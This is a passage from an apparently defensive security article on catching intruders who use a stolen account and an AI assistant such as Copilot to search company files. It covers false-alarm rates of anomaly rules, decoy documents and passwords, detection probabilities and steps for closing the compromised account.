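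Even if that 1.1% rate applied only once per user per day, 10,000 users would produce 110 false alarms daily. The software seems to have judged activity in windows of about two minutes, or 240 in an eight-hour day, which would bring the total to over 26,000. The intruders were also students who weren't using an AI assistant. With one, an intruder can replace a wide search with a few questions, much like those any new employee would ask.

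Alerting only when two unusual things happen together greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a second rule flags sign-ins from an unfamiliar place or device, and 1% of honest users trigger it each day. Suppose also that there is one intruder a month, who has a 60% chance of triggering the search rule and, independently, an 80% chance of triggering the sign-in rule.

| Rule | False alarms a month | Chance of catching the intruder | Share of alerts that are real |
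|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual search | 300 | 60% | 1 in 500 |
| Unusual sign-in | 3,000 | 80% | 1 in 3,750 |
| Both, if unrelated among honest users | 3 | 48% | 1 in 7 |
| Both, if 10% of unusual searchers also have unusual sign-ins | 30 | 48% | 1 in 64 |

The last row is probably more realistic, since an employee on a business trip signs in from a hotel and searches for documents she would normally find at her desk. Requiring both signals also misses more than half of the intruders. A company could act immediately on accounts that trigger both rules and review the remaining search alerts weekly, which would still help establish what a slower thief took.

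Security companies sell rules of this kind. Splunk's *Suspicious Microsoft 365 Copilot Activities* includes alerts for unapproved devices, unusual session origins, failed sign-ins and odd patterns of use, and classes all four as anomalies. Vectra AI's *Suspicious Copilot for M365 Access* describes an alert for a Copilot session from an unusual location for the user. Neither gives a false-alarm rate. Sign-in signals don't detect a dishonest employee who uses their usual laptop in their usual office.

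### Decoy documents

A decoy document is a file or email that honest staff have no reason to open, placed where an intruder is likely to find it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that any contact with a decoy is therefore suspicious by design. An alert triggered by that contact doesn't depend on knowing what normal searching looks like.

Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, planted 10 to 40 decoys on a laboratory computer and had 40 volunteers search it as intruders. All the volunteers touched a decoy within ten minutes, 17 of them in the first minute and another ten in the second. Detection took 3.6 minutes on average with ten decoys and 1.2 to 1.6 minutes with more.

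Honest users touched decoys too. In one study, four groups of 13 students planted decoys on their own computers. Over about a week, there were two accidental contacts in the group with 10 decoys per person, six with 20, nine with 30 and 24 with 40. The researcher judged 20 the best compromise. At the rate of the 10-decoy group, 10,000 employees with ten decoys each would set off about 1,500 false alarms a week, far more than the 70 from the unusual-search rule. A company should therefore use far fewer decoys and keep them out of busy folders.

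A more recent trial produced far fewer alerts. In the talk *From Lure to Alert*, Microsoft security engineer O'Donnell (2026) describes 50 decoy emails that a team left in place for three months. They triggered three alerts, of which two were harmless and one exposed a departing employee who was collecting mail. That alert came two days after removal of the employee's access had begun, and the investigation started within an hour. O'Donnell doesn't say how many intruders or employees collecting mail the decoys missed.

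In a second trial, the team had stopped watching decoys on two subjects and kept those on eight others. The attackers made only two searches, on the two subjects the team had dropped. O'Donnell concludes that attackers don't always behave like professional testers.

Decoys have to work differently when an intruder can search with an AI assistant. In Ben Salem's experiment, 88% of decoy contacts came from browsing folders by hand, and decoys in conspicuous places caught more people than decoys with more tempting contents. An intruder who asks the assistant never sees the folders, so a decoy's wording probably matters more than its location. O'Donnell notes that existing decoys often rely on someone clicking a link in the file. If the assistant summarises the file, nobody clicks the link, so the alert should come from the audit log's list of files accessed.

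Decoys bring a new source of false alarms, because the assistant may open one while answering an honest question. This would be common if Concentric AI's odd figure of about a thousand sensitive records per Copilot interaction were right. In a 2026 conference session, the security company Semperis stresses the need to filter out contacts with decoys that the service itself generates and to tie the rest to a person. A company that uses decoys should also make sure they can't mislead staff. If a decoy contains a false bank account number, the assistant may give that number to somebody in accounts.

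Decoy passwords work later in the intrusion, when somebody tries to log in with one. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance that an intruder who picks one password at random picks a decoy and sets off the alarm:

P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real passwords the intruder can see, k is the number of decoys, and β is the share of decoy uses that the alarm misses. The marketing employee's account could open twelve files with passwords. If each file holds one password and the alarm never fails, adding twelve decoys gives a 50% chance of detection on the first try and about 89% by the third. If a clean-up leaves only three real passwords, the same twelve decoys give an 80% chance on the first try. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* warns that the chance of detection can fall sharply if something about the passwords shows which are real. For example, an intruder can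 sometimes recognize decoys made from a template by their length or opening characters.

### Closing the account

The company should end all the account's sessions first and then change its password, because a new password alone may leave the intruder signed in. Even then, some programs can keep using an existing token until it expires, often for about an hour, unless the service checks for cancelled sessions. Staff should also look for sign-in methods, devices or app permissions the intruder added, since any of these could let them back in.

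The next step is to remove the account's access to the AI assistant. A rule that blocks only the standalone Copilot leaves the versions in Word and other programs available, so removing the licence or disabling the whole account is safer. If the employee had connected ChatGPT or Claude to company files, an administrator has to cut those connections separately.

The team then uses the audit log to list what the assistant retrieved, and adds any files the intruder opened or downloaded directly. O'Donnell's team used the session identifier to connect an alert to the sign-in behind it and to everything else done in the same session. This separates the intruder's activity from the employee's when both used the account on the same day.

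Last, the team replaces every password in the retrieved files, including those nobody has tried. The playbook recommends the same for credentials exposed through Azure AI, according to TechInformed. A company that has audited its permissions already has a list of files containing passwords and can compare it with the retrieved files in minutes. Without that list, someone has to read all 140 files, and the intruder can keep trying logins in the meantime.

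Microsoft warns that teams without a prepared procedure for AI incidents improvise, which lengthens dwell time. Suppose an intruder starts the half-hour search at nine in the evening, touches a decoy after five minutes and finds a working password after 15. Suppose also that an analyst needs 15 minutes to end the sessions and another hour to replace the password.

| Response | Sessions end | How long the password stays usable |
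|---|---|---|
| Automatic, one minute after the decoy alert | 21:06 | The intruder never finds it |
| Analyst on call starts an hour after the alert | 22:20 | About 2 hours |
| Analyst starts at eight the next morning | 08:15 | 12 hours |

Only the automatic response interrupts the search. In the detection model, a search shorter than the company's response delay always finishes, and the response in O'Donnell's successful case took an hour. If audit records take an hour to arrive, even an automatic rule that reads them will act too late to stop the search. The analyst on call can still prevent much of the damage, because the intruder has not yet used the password, and Unit 42's median time to data theft was two days.

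Automatic lockouts are practical only if false alarms are rare. Most companies would accept three employees a month losing their sessions and having to prove who they are, but at ten a day somebody would switch the rule off. Ending a session automatically therefore makes sense when an account touches a decoy from an unfamiliar device, while unusual searching by itself should go to a person for review. A company whose analysts work only office hours might set a lower threshold for lockouts at night, when no one is available to check alerts and fewer employees would notice a mistaken lockout.
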